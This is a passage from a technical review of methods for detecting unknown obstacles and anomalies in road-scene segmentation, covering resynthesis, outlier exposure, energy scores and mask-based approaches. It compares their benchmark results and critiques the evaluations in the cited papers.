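According to the theory behind these methods, the rebuilt image reveals the object. Lis and colleagues tested this for road inpainting by changing one part of the method at a time and retraining the discrepancy network in versions that had one. The entries give AP and FPR95 in per cent, scored on the road only. The first column of results is for their own daylight images, which later became part of RoadObstacle21.

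| Version | Own obstacle images | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 84.7 / 2.3 | 87.0 / 3.1 |
| Second copy of the photograph instead of the inpainted image | 81.9 / 2.8 | 84.8 / 2.9 |
| Image painted from labels instead of the inpainted image | 69.9 / 8.4 | 75.6 / 5.4 |
| Plain colour difference instead of the discrepancy network | 15.3 / 40.2 | 21.1 / 48.4 |

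When the network is given two copies of the same photograph, it has nothing to compare, yet it loses less than three points of AP. Inpainting therefore seems to add little, although Lis and colleagues conclude that it is important. Most of the performance comes from the network having learned to recognise things pasted onto a road, which it can do from the photograph alone. Using an image rebuilt from labels gives a worse result than using no rebuilt image.

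The choice of training examples seems to matter more. On the same obstacle images, the original resynthesis method, trained on swapped labels, had an AP of 34.5%. The version in the third row also generates the image from labels, but it was trained on pasted obstacles and reached 69.9%. It also differs in its blur and noise and searches only the road, so the training examples may not account for the whole gain. The 2019 experiments also suggest that the rebuilt image matters less. A discrepancy network given the photograph and the labels but no rebuilt image was less accurate than the full version, but still competitive.

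Di Biase and colleagues tested SynBoost's components in a similar way on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, averaging results over five training runs. Their improved version of plain resynthesis scored 6% AP. SynBoost without the void examples or the uncertainty maps reached 15%. Adding the void examples raised this to 39%, and adding the uncertainty maps raised it to 58%. The final averaging step lowered AP to 55% but cut FPR95 from 66% to 40%, because the discrepancy network is itself overconfident and averaging reduces that overconfidence.

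Softmax entropy alone had done poorly on the hidden part of this test, so confidence is far more useful as an input to a trained comparison than as a score on its own. The generator stayed the same through every step from 6% to 58%, so the gains came from better information for the discrepancy network and better training examples. This agrees with Chan and colleagues' remark that the discrepancy module is what limits these methods.

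### Artefacts, small objects and diffusion models

A generator's own errors still make detection less accurate on unfamiliar roads. On the brick road in RoadObstacle21, resynthesis had an AP of 12.1%, below the 32.7% of softmax confidence, while inpainting, which copies the bricks from the surroundings, reached 93.5%. But inpainting's AP was only 21.0% on cracked road and 29.4% on wet road that reflected the sun, compared with at least 77% on each of the other five surfaces. A crack or a patch of glare differs from the surface around it just as an obstacle does, so the inpainting network may erase it too, and the discrepancy network must then classify the difference as harmless.

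Small objects can vanish before the comparison begins, because SynBoost's discrepancy network works on images of 512 × 256 pixels, a quarter of the original width and height. An obstacle that covers 50 pixels in the original image covers about three in the smaller one. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 covers 18 pixels at full size. Di Biase and colleagues list objects of a few pixels among SynBoost's common failures, along with objects that blend into the background and scenes that do not look like city streets.

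Smaller images save computing time, but segmentation took 1.26 of the 1.51 seconds SynBoost needed per image on a desktop graphics card. A version with lighter segmentation and generator networks needed 0.18 seconds, but AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images fell from 55.1% to 36.0%. Di Biase and colleagues expect better segmentation and generator networks to improve the method further.

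Diffusion models are newer image generators that work by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) reports that the earlier work using them to outline unknown regions came from medicine and industrial inspection. One such approach rebuilds the image and uses the reconstruction error as the score. According to the paper, street scenes are harder because the images are too large for a diffusion model to process directly and the scenes vary so much that it is difficult to model what normal looks like.

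A sharper generator would not by itself remove the limits of the older methods, because it would have to reproduce unfamiliar gravel, cracks and glare without also reproducing an unfamiliar crate. Autoencoders failed because they copied the crate, while generators that work from labels failed to reproduce the gravel, cracks and glare. Even perfect inpainting might add little to a discrepancy network that finds most obstacles without it. Diffusion would help more if it improved the comparison itself, for example by reliably measuring how unlikely each part of the scene is.

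## The view that the network must be trained on stand-in unknowns

Road inpainting and SynBoost owed much of their success to their training examples, which were pasted obstacles for road inpainting and Cityscapes void objects for SynBoost. *Outlier exposure* uses such examples without rebuilding the image. It trains the network to give a high anomaly score to objects outside its classes. Supporters argue that the loss in ordinary training doesn't reward low confidence on such objects, so engineers have to teach it if it doesn't arise by itself. No set of stand-ins can include everything a car might meet, so this view also assumes that what a network learns from some unknown objects carries over to others.

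Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested that assumption on classifiers for whole images and texts. To the usual loss they added a term that is smallest when the network spreads its probability evenly over all classes on the stand-ins. For CIFAR-10, the stand-ins came from a huge collection of small web pictures, and the unfamiliar test images came from other collections. With one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, the share of familiar images falsely flagged at 95% recall fell from 34.9% to 9.5%, and AP rose from 59.2% to 90.5%. The gain was smaller for CIFAR-100, where the false-alarm rate fell from 62.7% to 38.5%. A classifier for house numbers learned to detect emojis and street-sign letters, although its stand-ins were ordinary photographs.

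### The void classifier

Cityscapes already contains stand-ins, because its void pixels show things that fit none of the 19 classes. The *void classifier* of Blum and colleagues gives the network a twentieth output, trains it on those pixels and uses its probability as the anomaly score:

$$s_z(x) = \sigma_{\text{void}}(f_z(x))$$

On the hidden Fishyscapes Lost and Found test, this approach reached an AP of 10.3%, compared with 1.8% for softmax confidence, and halved FPR95 to 22.1%. The network's mean IoU on its original task, Cityscapes segmentation, fell from 80.3% to 70.4%.

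In the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, Chan and colleagues measured an AP of 36.8% for the void classifier on RoadAnomaly21, above the 28.0% of softmax confidence. The void classifier did worse than softmax on RoadObstacle21 (9.2% against 15.7%) and on the reduced Lost and Found set (4.4% against 30.1%). Its main fault on RoadObstacle21 was missing obstacles. At the most lenient overlap threshold, it missed 350 of the 388 but raised only 350 false alarms, fewer than a quarter as many as softmax. The void classifier ran on an older and weaker backbone than softmax, which may explain part of the gap.

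Blum and colleagues also tried training the network to produce high softmax entropy on the void pixels, and used that entropy as the score. On Fishyscapes Lost and Found, AP fell from 2.9% without this training to 1.7% with it, although FPR95 improved from 44.8% to 30.6%. They concluded that a separate void class works better than maximising entropy. Within two years, however, entropy maximisation with different stand-ins led the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison.

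### Maximising entropy on everyday photographs

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk (2020), in *Entropy Maximization and Meta Classification for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, argue that the void pixels are too uniform and too specific to Cityscapes. They took their stand-ins from COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, and retrained a network that could already segment street scenes. The loss has two parts:

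$$L = (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log \sigma_y(f(x))\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{c=1}^{q}\log \sigma_c(f(x'))\Big]$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$ is the set of Cityscapes pixels with their labels $y$, $D_{\text{out}}$ is the set of COCO pixels, $q$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ is the weight of the second term. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term treats every class as equally correct for a COCO pixel, so it is lowest when the network gives every class the same probability.

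The second part is smallest when all classes have the same probability. The curve of $-\log$ bends upwards, so the average of $-\log$ over several numbers is at least $-\log$ of their average (Jensen's inequality). The probabilities add up to one and therefore average $1/q$:

$$-\frac{1}{q}\sum_{c}\log\sigma_c \;\ge\; -\log\Big(\frac{1}{q}\sum_{c}\sigma_c\Big) = \log q$$

The two sides are equal only if every $\sigma_c$ is $1/q$, which is also where softmax entropy reaches its maximum of $\log q$. With 19 classes, the lowest possible loss is 2.94. The earlier pixel, with logits of 8, 4 and seventeen zeros, has a loss of 7.39 because each of the seventeen classes with almost no probability contributes a large logarithm. The slope of the loss in the logit of class $c$ is $\sigma_c - 1/q$. Training therefore lowers this pixel's logit for person, which has a probability of 97.7%, and slightly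 raises the logits of the other classes.

Chan and colleagues removed all COCO images that show Cityscapes classes, such as people, cars or traffic lights, and all images less than 480 pixels high or wide. That left 46,751 images. In each epoch, or pass through the training data, they mixed 297 randomly chosen COCO images with the 2,975 Cityscapes training images. The second part of the loss had a weight of $\lambda = 0.9$. Retraining took only four epochs, so it used at most 1,188 COCO images, about 2.5% of those available.

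On the Lost and Found test images, AP rose from 46% to 76% and FPR95 fell from 35% to 9%, compared with the entropy of the same network before retraining. On the 30 validation images of Fishyscapes Static, AP rose from 28% to 81%. Mean IoU on Cityscapes fell only from 90% to 89%. A weaker network's AP on Lost and Found also rose, from 36% to 51%, but its mean IoU fell by four points.

In the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison, entropy maximisation had the highest AP on both tracks:

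| Test set | AP | FPR95 | Average component F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |
| Lost and Found, reduced set | 77.9 | 9.7 | 55.0 |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | 44.3 | 37.7 | 30.0 |

On RoadAnomaly21, at the lowest overlap threshold, entropy maximisation found 177 of the 262 objects, only ten more than image resynthesis, but with 413 false alarms it raised about a third as many as image resynthesis did. It did much worse on the Fishyscapes validation images, scoring about 20 points of AP below SynBoost. It took 1.07 seconds to process an image, about the same as plain softmax, because the retrained network still needs only one pass.

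### Removing false alarms in a second stage

Raising the entropy on unknown objects can also raise it elsewhere. When Chan and colleagues flagged every pixel with at least half the maximum entropy, retraining reduced missed objects on Lost and Found from 662 to 415 but increased false alarms from 809 to 1,215. They therefore added a second classifier that judges each connected patch of flagged pixels as a whole.

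Logistic regression, a simple linear model, estimates whether each patch touches a real unknown object, and the method drops the patch if the estimate is no. The model uses the average and variance of several pixel scores in the patch, including entropy and the gap in probability between the two most probable classes. It also uses geometric features, such as the patch's size and the ratio of its interior to its boundary. A patch counts as correct if it overlaps a real unknown object by even one pixel, a much more lenient rule than the one behind component F1.

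The reported 52% cut in errors combines the effects of retraining and the second stage. The table shows how each performs alone. The entropy threshold is a fraction of the maximum possible entropy. Chan and colleagues consider only thresholds of 0.3 or more, because lower ones harm ordinary segmentation too much.

| Version | Threshold | False alarms | Missed objects | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
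| Ordinary network | 0.6 | 158 | 1,084 | 1,242 |
| Outlier training only | 0.6 | 327 | 613 | 940 |
| Second stage only | 0.3 | 412 | 302 | 714 |
| Both | 0.3 | 290 | 308 | 598 |

The second stage achieves most of the reduction, since it cuts errors by 43% even without outlier training. Adding outlier training reduces false alarms but barely changes the number of missed objects.

The second stage also had an advantage that a car would not have, because Chan and colleagues judged each patch with a model fitted to the true labels of all the other patches from the Lost and Found test images. Many of those images are neighbouring frames that show the same object, so the model was probably fitted to near-copies of the patch being judged. The AP figures for the SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks don't depend on this stage, because they are computed directly from the entropy of each pixel.

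### PEBAL and the energy score

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Pixel-wise Energy-biased Abstention Learning for Anomaly Segmentation on Complex Urban Driving Scenes*, object to high entropy as a training target. A network may be unsure about an ordinary bush, and teaching it more uncertainty can make such false alarms worse. Their method, *PEBAL*, scores each pixel by its *free energy*:

$$E_z(x) = -\log \sum_{c} e^{f_z^c(x)}$$

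The sum runs over the known classes. Like MaxLogit, this score keeps the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The two earlier pixels with logits (2, −4, −4) and (12, 6, 6) have energies of about −2.0 and −12.0, so the first counts as more anomalous.

Ordinary training does not constrain the energy's level, so PEBAL sets targets for it. A familiar pixel adds $(\max(0, E + 12))^2$ to the loss and a stand-in pixel adds $(\max(0, -6 - E))^2$. Familiar pixels incur no penalty once their energy is −12 or lower, and stand-ins incur none once theirs is −6 or higher. This should leave a gap between the two groups where an engineer can set a threshold.

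PEBAL also gives the network an extra class for abstaining, meaning that it declines to choose a known class. For a familiar pixel with true class $y$, the abstention loss is

$$-\log\Big(p_y + \frac{p_{\text{abstain}}}{a}\Big), \qquad a = E^2$$

(Tian and colleagues print logits in place of the probabilities $p$, presumably by mistake, since the logarithm of a negative logit is undefined.) If the network puts all its probability on abstaining, the loss is $\log a$. This is 4.97 at an energy of −12 and 1.39 at −2, so the loss penalises abstaining more where the pixel looks familiar. Two more terms favour similar energies in neighbouring pixels and sparse anomalies. The final score is the energy, smoothed over neighbouring pixels, rather than the probability of the extra class.

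Tian and colleagues also changed how the stand-ins are presented in training. A network trained on whole COCO photographs, such as one of a kitchen, could learn to flag photographs that don't look like street scenes. Their *AnomalyMix* procedure cuts objects out of COCO images along the labelled outlines and pastes them into Cityscapes images, so that each training image has both normal and anomalous pixels. They retrained only the last block of the network, with 1.3 million parameters, while entropy maximisation retrained all 137.1 million. Mean IoU on Cityscapes fell by less than one point.

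On the hidden Fishyscapes tests, PEBAL reached an AP of 44.2% and an FPR95 of 7.6% on Lost and Found, and an AP of 92.4% and an FPR95 of 1.7% on Static. On the original Lost and Found test, its AP was 78.3% and its FPR95 was 0.8%, compared with 69.0% and 8.0% for training on the same pasted objects with an extra class and entropy maximisation. Each of the two main parts of PEBAL's loss was only slightly better than this baseline when used alone, with an AP of 70.2% for the energy targets and 72.7% for abstention with a fixed penalty. Together they reached 77.2%, and the smoothness and sparsity terms added about another point.

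PEBAL did less well on the web images of Road Anomaly, with an AP of 45.1% and an FPR95 of 44.6% using the WideResNet38 backbone. Switching to ResNet101 raised AP to 62.4%, although the stand-ins came from the same source. Tian and colleagues name Road Anomaly as the method's weak point and say they want the method to generalise better to diverse objects.

### DenseHybrid

Training a detector on stand-ins can leave gaps where the stand-ins do not reach. Grcić, Bevandić and Šegvić (2022), in *DenseHybrid*, illustrate this with points on a plane. A classifier trained to separate familiar points from stand-ins fails on test anomalies in regions that the stand-ins don't cover. A model of how likely each point is under the familiar data has a different fault, because it often gives anomalies a high likelihood too. DenseHybrid combines the two in one score:

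$$s(x) = \ln P(d_{\text{out}} \mid x) - \ln \hat p(x), \qquad \hat p(x) = \sum_c e^{f^c(x)}$$

The first term comes from a small extra output that estimates the probability that a pixel belongs to the stand-in data ($d_{\text{out}}$). The second term treats the logits as logarithms of unnormalised joint probabilities of image content and class. Summing their exponentials over the classes gives an unnormalised likelihood of the content. A true probability would require a normalising constant, which nobody can compute for images of this size, but leaving it out does not change the ranking because it is the same everywhere.

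The term $-\ln \hat p(x)$ is the free energy from PEBAL, so DenseHybrid adds a learned correction to an energy score. If two pixels both have an energy of −8, and the extra output gives one a probability of 1% and the other 90%, their scores are −12.6 and −8.1, and the second pixel ranks as more anomalous.

During training, Grcić and colleagues paste objects from ADE20k, another collection of labelled photographs, into street images. The loss pushes $P(d_{\text{out}} \mid x)$ up and $\hat p(x)$ down on the pasted pixels. On familiar pixels, it pushes $P(d_{\text{out}} \mid x)$ down. The ordinary classification loss also raises the logit of the correct class on these pixels, which helps keep the likelihood high.

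On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, the extra output alone had an AP of 42.9% and an FPR95 of 42.1%. The likelihood alone reached 60.5% and 7.4%, and the combination 63.8% and 6.1%, so the likelihood accounts for most of the combination's performance. Both were trained on the pasted objects, so this comparison can't show how either would perform without stand-ins.

The table compares the four methods, giving AP and FPR95 in per cent. The results for PEBAL and DenseHybrid come from their own papers. The void classifier's first two rows come from Blum and colleagues, and its other results come from the SegmentMeIfYouCan comparison.

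| Test set | Void classifier | Entropy maximisation on COCO | PEBAL | DenseHybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found, hidden test | 10.3 / 22.1 | – | 44.2 / 7.6 | 43.9 / 6.2 |
| Fishyscapes Static, hidden test | 45.0 / 19.4 | 87 / 9 | 92.4 / 1.7 | 72.3 / 5.5 |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 36.8 / 63.5 | 85.5 / 15.0 | – | 78.0 / 9.8 |
| RoadObstacle21 | 9.2 / 41.5 | 85.1 / 0.8 | – | 87.1 / 0.2 |
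| Lost and Found, reduced set | 4.4 / 47.0 | 77.9 / 9.7 | – | 78.7 / 2.1 |

Grcić and colleagues state that DenseHybrid beats contemporary methods by a wide margin on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks. But they leave entropy maximisation out of their comparison, and its AP is higher than DenseHybrid's on RoadAnomaly21 and only two points lower on RoadObstacle21. DenseHybrid has the lower FPR95 on both. For these tracks, Grcić and colleagues also trained on street images from two other datasets, Vistas and WildDash 2, so seeing more kinds of road may have helped.

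They also measured how false alarms affect ordinary segmentation, using a threshold test much like that of Jung and colleagues but on the simulated StreetHazards images. DenseHybrid's mean IoU fell from 63.0% without unknown objects to 45.8% under this test. With softmax confidence, it fell further, from 65.0% to 35.1%. Even after outlier training, a threshold strict enough to catch nearly all unknown pixels removes much of the correct segmentation.

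### Whether the stand-ins give away the test

If a network trained on photographs of cats as stand-in unknowns then flags a dog, it may have learned to recognise anything outside its 19 classes, or it may have learned what furry animals look like. In the second case, the test measures familiarity with a longer list of objects, and the network could still miss an object that resembles nothing on that list. Blum and colleagues hid the Fishyscapes test data because of a similar worry.

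Chan and colleagues partly concede the point in their paper on entropy maximisation. They note that the test images contain dogs, which share visual features with the cats in the COCO training images, but they count pylons, bloated plastic bags and styrofoam among the truly new objects.

The overlap may be larger than their example suggests. COCO also has a class for dogs, and the filter that Chan and colleagues describe removes only images showing Cityscapes classes. COCO has a class for each of the twelve kinds of object in Fishyscapes Static, including aeroplanes and televisions. So although the photographs differ, the AP of 87% on Static is weak evidence that the method finds new kinds of object. The same doubt applies to RoadAnomaly21, which contains many animals, since COCO has ten animal classes.

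One reply is that an engineer wants the car to stop for the dog, regardless of why the network flags it. That justifies using the method in a vehicle, but it doesn't show how well the method would work on an object unlike any of the stand-ins.

RoadObstacle21 gives better evidence on that question. Its obstacles include sleighs and tree stumps, which are not COCO classes, yet entropy maximisation has about the same AP there as on the animal-heavy RoadAnomaly21. However, some overlap with COCO remains, since the set contains stuffed toys and COCO has a teddy bear class. The task is also easier in some respects because only the road is scored.

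Road inpainting did well on RoadObstacle21 even though the obstacles pasted in for its training all came from known Cityscapes classes. A network can therefore learn, without training on unknown classes, to recognize that something does not belong on the road. But this applies only to obstacles on a road, whereas outlier exposure is supposed to work anywhere in the scene.

Tian and colleagues tested how the variety of stand-ins affects detection. After excluding COCO images that contained objects from their anomaly test sets, they trained PEBAL on random selections of COCO's 80 classes and averaged the results over six runs. AP on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images was 53.6% with 1% of the classes (in practice, one class), 55.1% with 10%, 57.9% with 75%, and 58.8% with the full set. Without outlier training, the same network's energy score had an AP of 16.1%.

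A single class produced almost 90% of the gain, and about the same share on Static. Some runs used objects unlikely to appear on a road, such as dining tables, laptops or clocks. This result is hard to explain if the network merely memorises the objects it trains on. It fits the idea that a few stand-ins are enough to teach the network to give low energy only to familiar content.

The experiment has limits. Tian and colleagues used results on the same validation images to choose which saved version of the network to use. The Lost and Found part of those images has only seven types of object. The network may also have learned to recognise pasted objects in general, which would help more on Static than on real obstacles. The tests did not include Road Anomaly, where the objects are more varied and PEBAL was weakest. A stricter test would leave out all animals during training and then measure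 performance only on animals in real images.

### Outliers made by a computer

Generating outliers would avoid the need to choose real objects. Hendrycks and colleagues used familiar images distorted with noise as stand-ins, but the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of image. They report more success for a method by Lee and colleagues, which trains a generator to produce images near the boundaries between the classifier's classes. In the tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, however, real and varied images worked better than synthetic ones. Blum and colleagues considered a generator like Lee's impossible for images as large and complex as street scenes.

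Grcić and colleagues list a result on StreetHazards, a road-image benchmark, for one of their earlier methods, which trains on outliers generated by a network called Real NVP. Its AP was 12.7%, compared with 7.5% for softmax confidence and 11.6% for MaxLogit, neither of which uses stand-ins. Its FPR95 was 25.2%, slightly worse than MaxLogit's 22.5%. Standard outlier exposure with real pictures reached an AP of 14.6%, and DenseHybrid reached 30.2%.

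Real pictures therefore beat generated ones by only about two points of AP on StreetHazards, while DenseHybrid's different loss and score came with a much larger gain. A method that learns distances between the known classes, without any stand-ins, reached 14.7%, about the same as standard outlier exposure. On this set at least, a network could reach that level without training on unknown objects, and training on them was not enough to match DenseHybrid.

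## The view that whole regions should be judged, not single pixels

Entropy maximisation, PEBAL and DenseHybrid all score each pixel separately, so the middle of a crate can get a low score while its rim gets a high one, and stray pixels elsewhere can cause false alarms. PEBAL smooths its scores to reduce these errors. A *mask-based network* avoids the problem from the start by proposing whole regions and classifying each region once. Grcić, Šarić and Šegvić (2023) argue in *On Advantages of Mask-level Recognition for Outlier-aware Segmentation* that per-pixel classification wrongly treats neighbouring pixels as independent.

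Four methods from 2022 and 2023 (RbA, EAM, Mask2Anomaly and Maskomaly) build on *Mask2Former*, a segmentation network that Cheng and colleagues published in 2022. They differ in how they turn the regions it predicts into an anomaly score and in how much extra training they need.

### Queries, masks and the "no object" class

Mask2Former begins like a per-pixel network. A backbone extracts features, and a *pixel decoder* turns them into a list of numbers for each pixel. Mask2Former then uses a fixed set of *queries*, usually 100, instead of computing class scores from each pixel's list. Each query is also a list of numbers, which the network learns in training. A *transformer decoder* adapts the queries to the image by combining them with the image features and with each other.

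Each adapted query $n$ produces two things. The first is a mask: the network compares the query with every pixel's list and gives the pixel a membership $m_n(z)$ between 0 and 1. The second is a single set of class probabilities $p_n(k)$ for the whole mask, covering the 19 known classes and an extra class called "no object" or void. To label a pixel, the network adds up the queries' votes for each known class and picks the class with the highest total:

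$$L_k(z) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} p_n(k)\, m_n(z)$$

The "no object" probabilities play no part in this sum.

For training, the label map is split into one true mask per class, and a matching algorithm pairs each mask with the query that fits it best. The loss moves that query's mask towards the true mask and its class probabilities towards the right class. With 19 classes and 100 queries, at least 81 queries per image are unmatched, and the loss trains them to predict "no object". According to *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023), this part of the classification loss has a twentieth of the weight of the part for matched queries.

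In a per-pixel network, the 19 class probabilities add up to one at every pixel, but Mask2Former's mask memberships don't have to. They can all be close to zero at a pixel, or the only mask that covers the pixel can belong to "no object". In both cases all 19 class totals are low, so the output can show that the pixel fits no known class.

Grcić and colleagues point out that the usual per-pixel training loss skips void pixels, whereas a mask-based network incurs a penalty when a known-class mask covers them. An ordinary Mask2Former should therefore already learn something about unknown objects from the dogs and rubbish bins in the void regions of Cityscapes. If so, results "without stand-ins" are not entirely free of outlier exposure.

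### Scoring a pixel that no class claims

Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, found that individual queries specialise in particular classes. They trained Mask2Former on Cityscapes, ran it on BDD100K images and counted how often each query predicted a class with more than 98% confidence. For every class, a single query made most of these predictions. When they removed all the other queries, the IoU for that class hardly changed in most cases, and fell only for rare classes such as train, truck and bus.

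Each specialist therefore works much like a detector for its own class. *RbA*, short for "rejected by all", treats a pixel as unknown if none of these detectors claims it:

$$\text{RbA}(z) = -\sum_{k} \tanh L_k(z)$$

The tanh function compresses large totals more than small ones. Without it, the formula would be one minus the sum of the class scores, with the constant one dropped.

*EAM*, the score that Grcić and colleagues propose, first measures confidence for each mask and then distributes it over the pixels:

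$$s_{\text{EAM}}(z) = -\sum_n m_n(z)\, \max_k p_n(k)$$

Here $k$ runs over the known classes only. MaxLogit, applied to the same network, adds up the votes first and then takes the negative of the highest total, $-\max_k L_k(z)$. The order of these steps matters at edges, where two masks with different classes meet.

An invented example with two queries shows the difference. One query assigns 98% probability to road, the other assigns 98% to sidewalk, and both assign the remaining 2% to "no object". A higher score (closer to zero) indicates a stronger anomaly.

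| Pixel | Membership in road mask | Membership in sidewalk mask | MaxLogit | RbA | EAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain road | 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.97 | −0.76 | −0.98 |
| Kerb between the two | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.49 | −0.91 | −0.98 |
| Crate that neither mask claims | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Crate inside the road mask | 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.93 | −0.74 | −0.94 |

The third row is the rejected pixel, which is part of a crate. Its totals are 0.039 for road and 0.020 for sidewalk. Rescaling them to add up to one would give 67% and 33%, and would lose the evidence that neither class fits. All three scores rank this pixel as the most anomalous of the four.

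MaxLogit also makes the kerb look fairly unusual, because each class gets only half a vote. RbA and EAM add the two half votes together, so the kerb looks at least as familiar as plain road. None of the scores helps with the last crate, because the road mask covers it and it scores almost the same as the asphalt.

RbA and EAM differ when the network splits a whole region's probability between classes. Suppose a mask has a 50% probability of person and 40% of rider. RbA is about −0.84 inside the mask, which rates the region as more familiar than plain road, while EAM is −0.50, which rates it as less familiar. EAM is therefore more likely to detect an unknown object that resembles two known classes, but also more likely to flag an ordinary cyclist whose probability is split between person and rider.

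*Random Walk on Pixel Manifolds for Anomaly Segmentation of Complex Driving Scenes* (2024) attributes a pixel's high RbA score to low membership in every mask. This explanation is too narrow, because a "no object" mask can fully cover a pixel without lowering its score.

### Fine-tuning RbA and EAM

All three scores can be computed without any extra training on stand-ins, but RbA and EAM both improve with it. Nayal and colleagues pasted objects from 300 COCO images into Cityscapes scenes and retrained only the last layers that produce the masks and classes, about 0.21% of the network's parameters. On the pasted pixels, they added this loss:

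$$\left(\max\big(0,\; 5 + \textstyle\sum_k \tanh L_k(z)\big)\right)^2$$

The loss pushes all known-class totals towards zero. Mean IoU on Cityscapes hardly changed, falling from 82.25% to 82.20%.

In the printed formula, the sum of the tanh terms is never negative, so the max has no effect and the loss is identical to the squared difference between RbA and 5. Yet Nayal and colleagues list that squared difference as a separate, worse loss, with an AP of 80.7% on Road Anomaly against 85.4% for their own. Something the formulas do not show must explain the gap.

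They also fine-tuned PEBAL and DenseHybrid on the same Mask2Former network, which separates the effect of the score and loss from that of the network. The entries are AP and FPR95 in per cent.

| Method on the same network | Trained on stand-ins | Road Anomaly | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | No | 77.3 / 16.9 | 58.5 / 22.1 |
| RbA | No | 78.5 / 11.8 | 61.0 / 10.6 |
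| PEBAL | Yes | 79.0 / 7.2 | 62.7 / 25.6 |
| DenseHybrid | Yes | 78.6 / 12.3 | 36.9 / 21.1 |
| RbA | Yes | 85.4 / 6.9 | 70.8 / 6.3 |

Without stand-ins, RbA improves AP by only one to three points over MaxLogit, but it cuts FPR95 by about half on the Fishyscapes images. This fits the argument that edges cause false alarms when the threshold is low enough to catch the hardest objects. MaxLogit already reaches most of RbA's AP, so most of it comes from the network rather than the new score.

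But a mask-based network does not guarantee a good result. The figures above come from a recent transformer backbone, Swin-B. With the older WideResNet38 and no stand-ins, RbA reached an AP of only 21.6% and an FPR95 of 90.0% on Road Anomaly.

The Road Anomaly figures probably overstate RbA's performance somewhat, because Nayal and colleagues compared design choices on that set. They found, for example, that a single transformer decoder layer detects unknown objects better than the usual nine, although it makes ordinary segmentation worse. Ackermann and Sakaridis (2023) report in *Maskomaly* that 30 of the 60 Road Anomaly images are also in the RoadAnomaly21 test. The labels for part of that test are therefore public, and the same choices may have helped RbA there too.

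EAM needs no new loss to train with stand-ins for unknown obstacles. Grcić and colleagues pasted objects from ADE20k into street images and labelled them void, so every known-class mask has to leave them out. They first trained the network on street scenes from Cityscapes and Mapillary Vistas, then fine-tuned it on the pasted images for 2,000 steps. They trained the version without stand-ins on Cityscapes alone, so the difference between EAM's two sets of results reflects more varied streets as well as the pasted objects.

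Delić, Grcić and Šegvić (2024), in *Outlier detection by ensembling uncertainty with negative objectness*, later objected to training a network to be uncertain about stand-ins. They argued that this confuses doubt between known classes with recognition of the outlier class. Their score, *UNO*, uses a network with an extra output for outliers. It combines that output's probability with a measure of uncertainty about the known classes.

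### Mask2Anomaly

Rai, Cermelli and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking Anomalies in Road-Scene Segmentation*, started from a poor result. They subtracted the highest class total from one and used this as the anomaly score:

$$s(z) = 1 - \max_k L_k(z)$$

This ranks pixels the same way as MaxLogit. On the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images, an ordinary Mask2Former with a ResNet-50 backbone had an AP of 10.6% and an FPR95 of 89.4%. Switching to a Swin-S backbone raised AP to 31.0%. Nayal and colleagues got 58.5% with the same ranking on the same images, but they used the larger Swin-B and only one decoder layer. The choice of network can therefore matter far more than the choice of score.

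Mask2Anomaly makes three changes. The first concerns attention, the step in which a query gathers information from the image. In Mask2Former, a query attends only to pixels where its mask from the previous layer has a membership of at least 0.5. This works well for known classes, but an unknown object outside all of these masks gets little attention. *Global masked attention* adds a second term for the pixels outside the mask:

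$$X_{\text{out}} = \text{softmax}(A^F + QK^\top)V + \text{softmax}(A^B + QK^\top)V + X_{\text{in}}$$

Here $X_{\text{in}}$ and $X_{\text{out}}$ are the queries before and after the step, $Q$ is computed from the queries, and $K$ and $V$ are computed from the image. The mask term $A^F$ is zero inside the mask and minus infinity outside it, so pixels outside get no weight. $A^B$ does the reverse. With ResNet-50, this change alone raised AP to 32.4% and cut FPR95 to 26.0%. Mean IoU on Cityscapes also rose, from 77.4% to 80.5%.

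The second change is *mask contrastive learning*, a form of outlier exposure that uses objects pasted in from 300 COCO images. The loss should be $\frac{1}{2}s^2$ on familiar pixels and $\frac{1}{2}\max(0,\, 0.75 - s)^2$ on pasted ones, which pushes the score $s$ towards zero for familiar pixels and up to at least 0.75 for pasted ones. Rai and colleagues print $-\max_k L_k$ in place of $s$, which must be a slip, because that version would train the network to reject familiar pixels too.

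The third change, the *refinement mask*, needs no training. It uses the common distinction between "things", which can be counted, and "stuff", such as sky, vegetation and walls. Rai and colleagues assume that unknown objects in traffic are things and often stand on the road, so they set the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts stuff other than road. This removes many false alarms in the background, but it also removes any unknown object that the network has labelled as part of a wall or hedge.

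Their tests on the Fishyscapes Lost and Found validation images show how the parts interact:

| Version, with a ResNet-50 backbone | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Mask2Former | 10.6 | 89.4 |
| Global attention only | 32.4 | 26.0 |
| Global attention and refinement mask | 35.1 | 87.1 |
| Contrastive learning and refinement mask | 57.2 | 31.9 |
| Global attention and contrastive learning | 69.0 | 24.1 |
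| All three | 69.4 | 9.5 |

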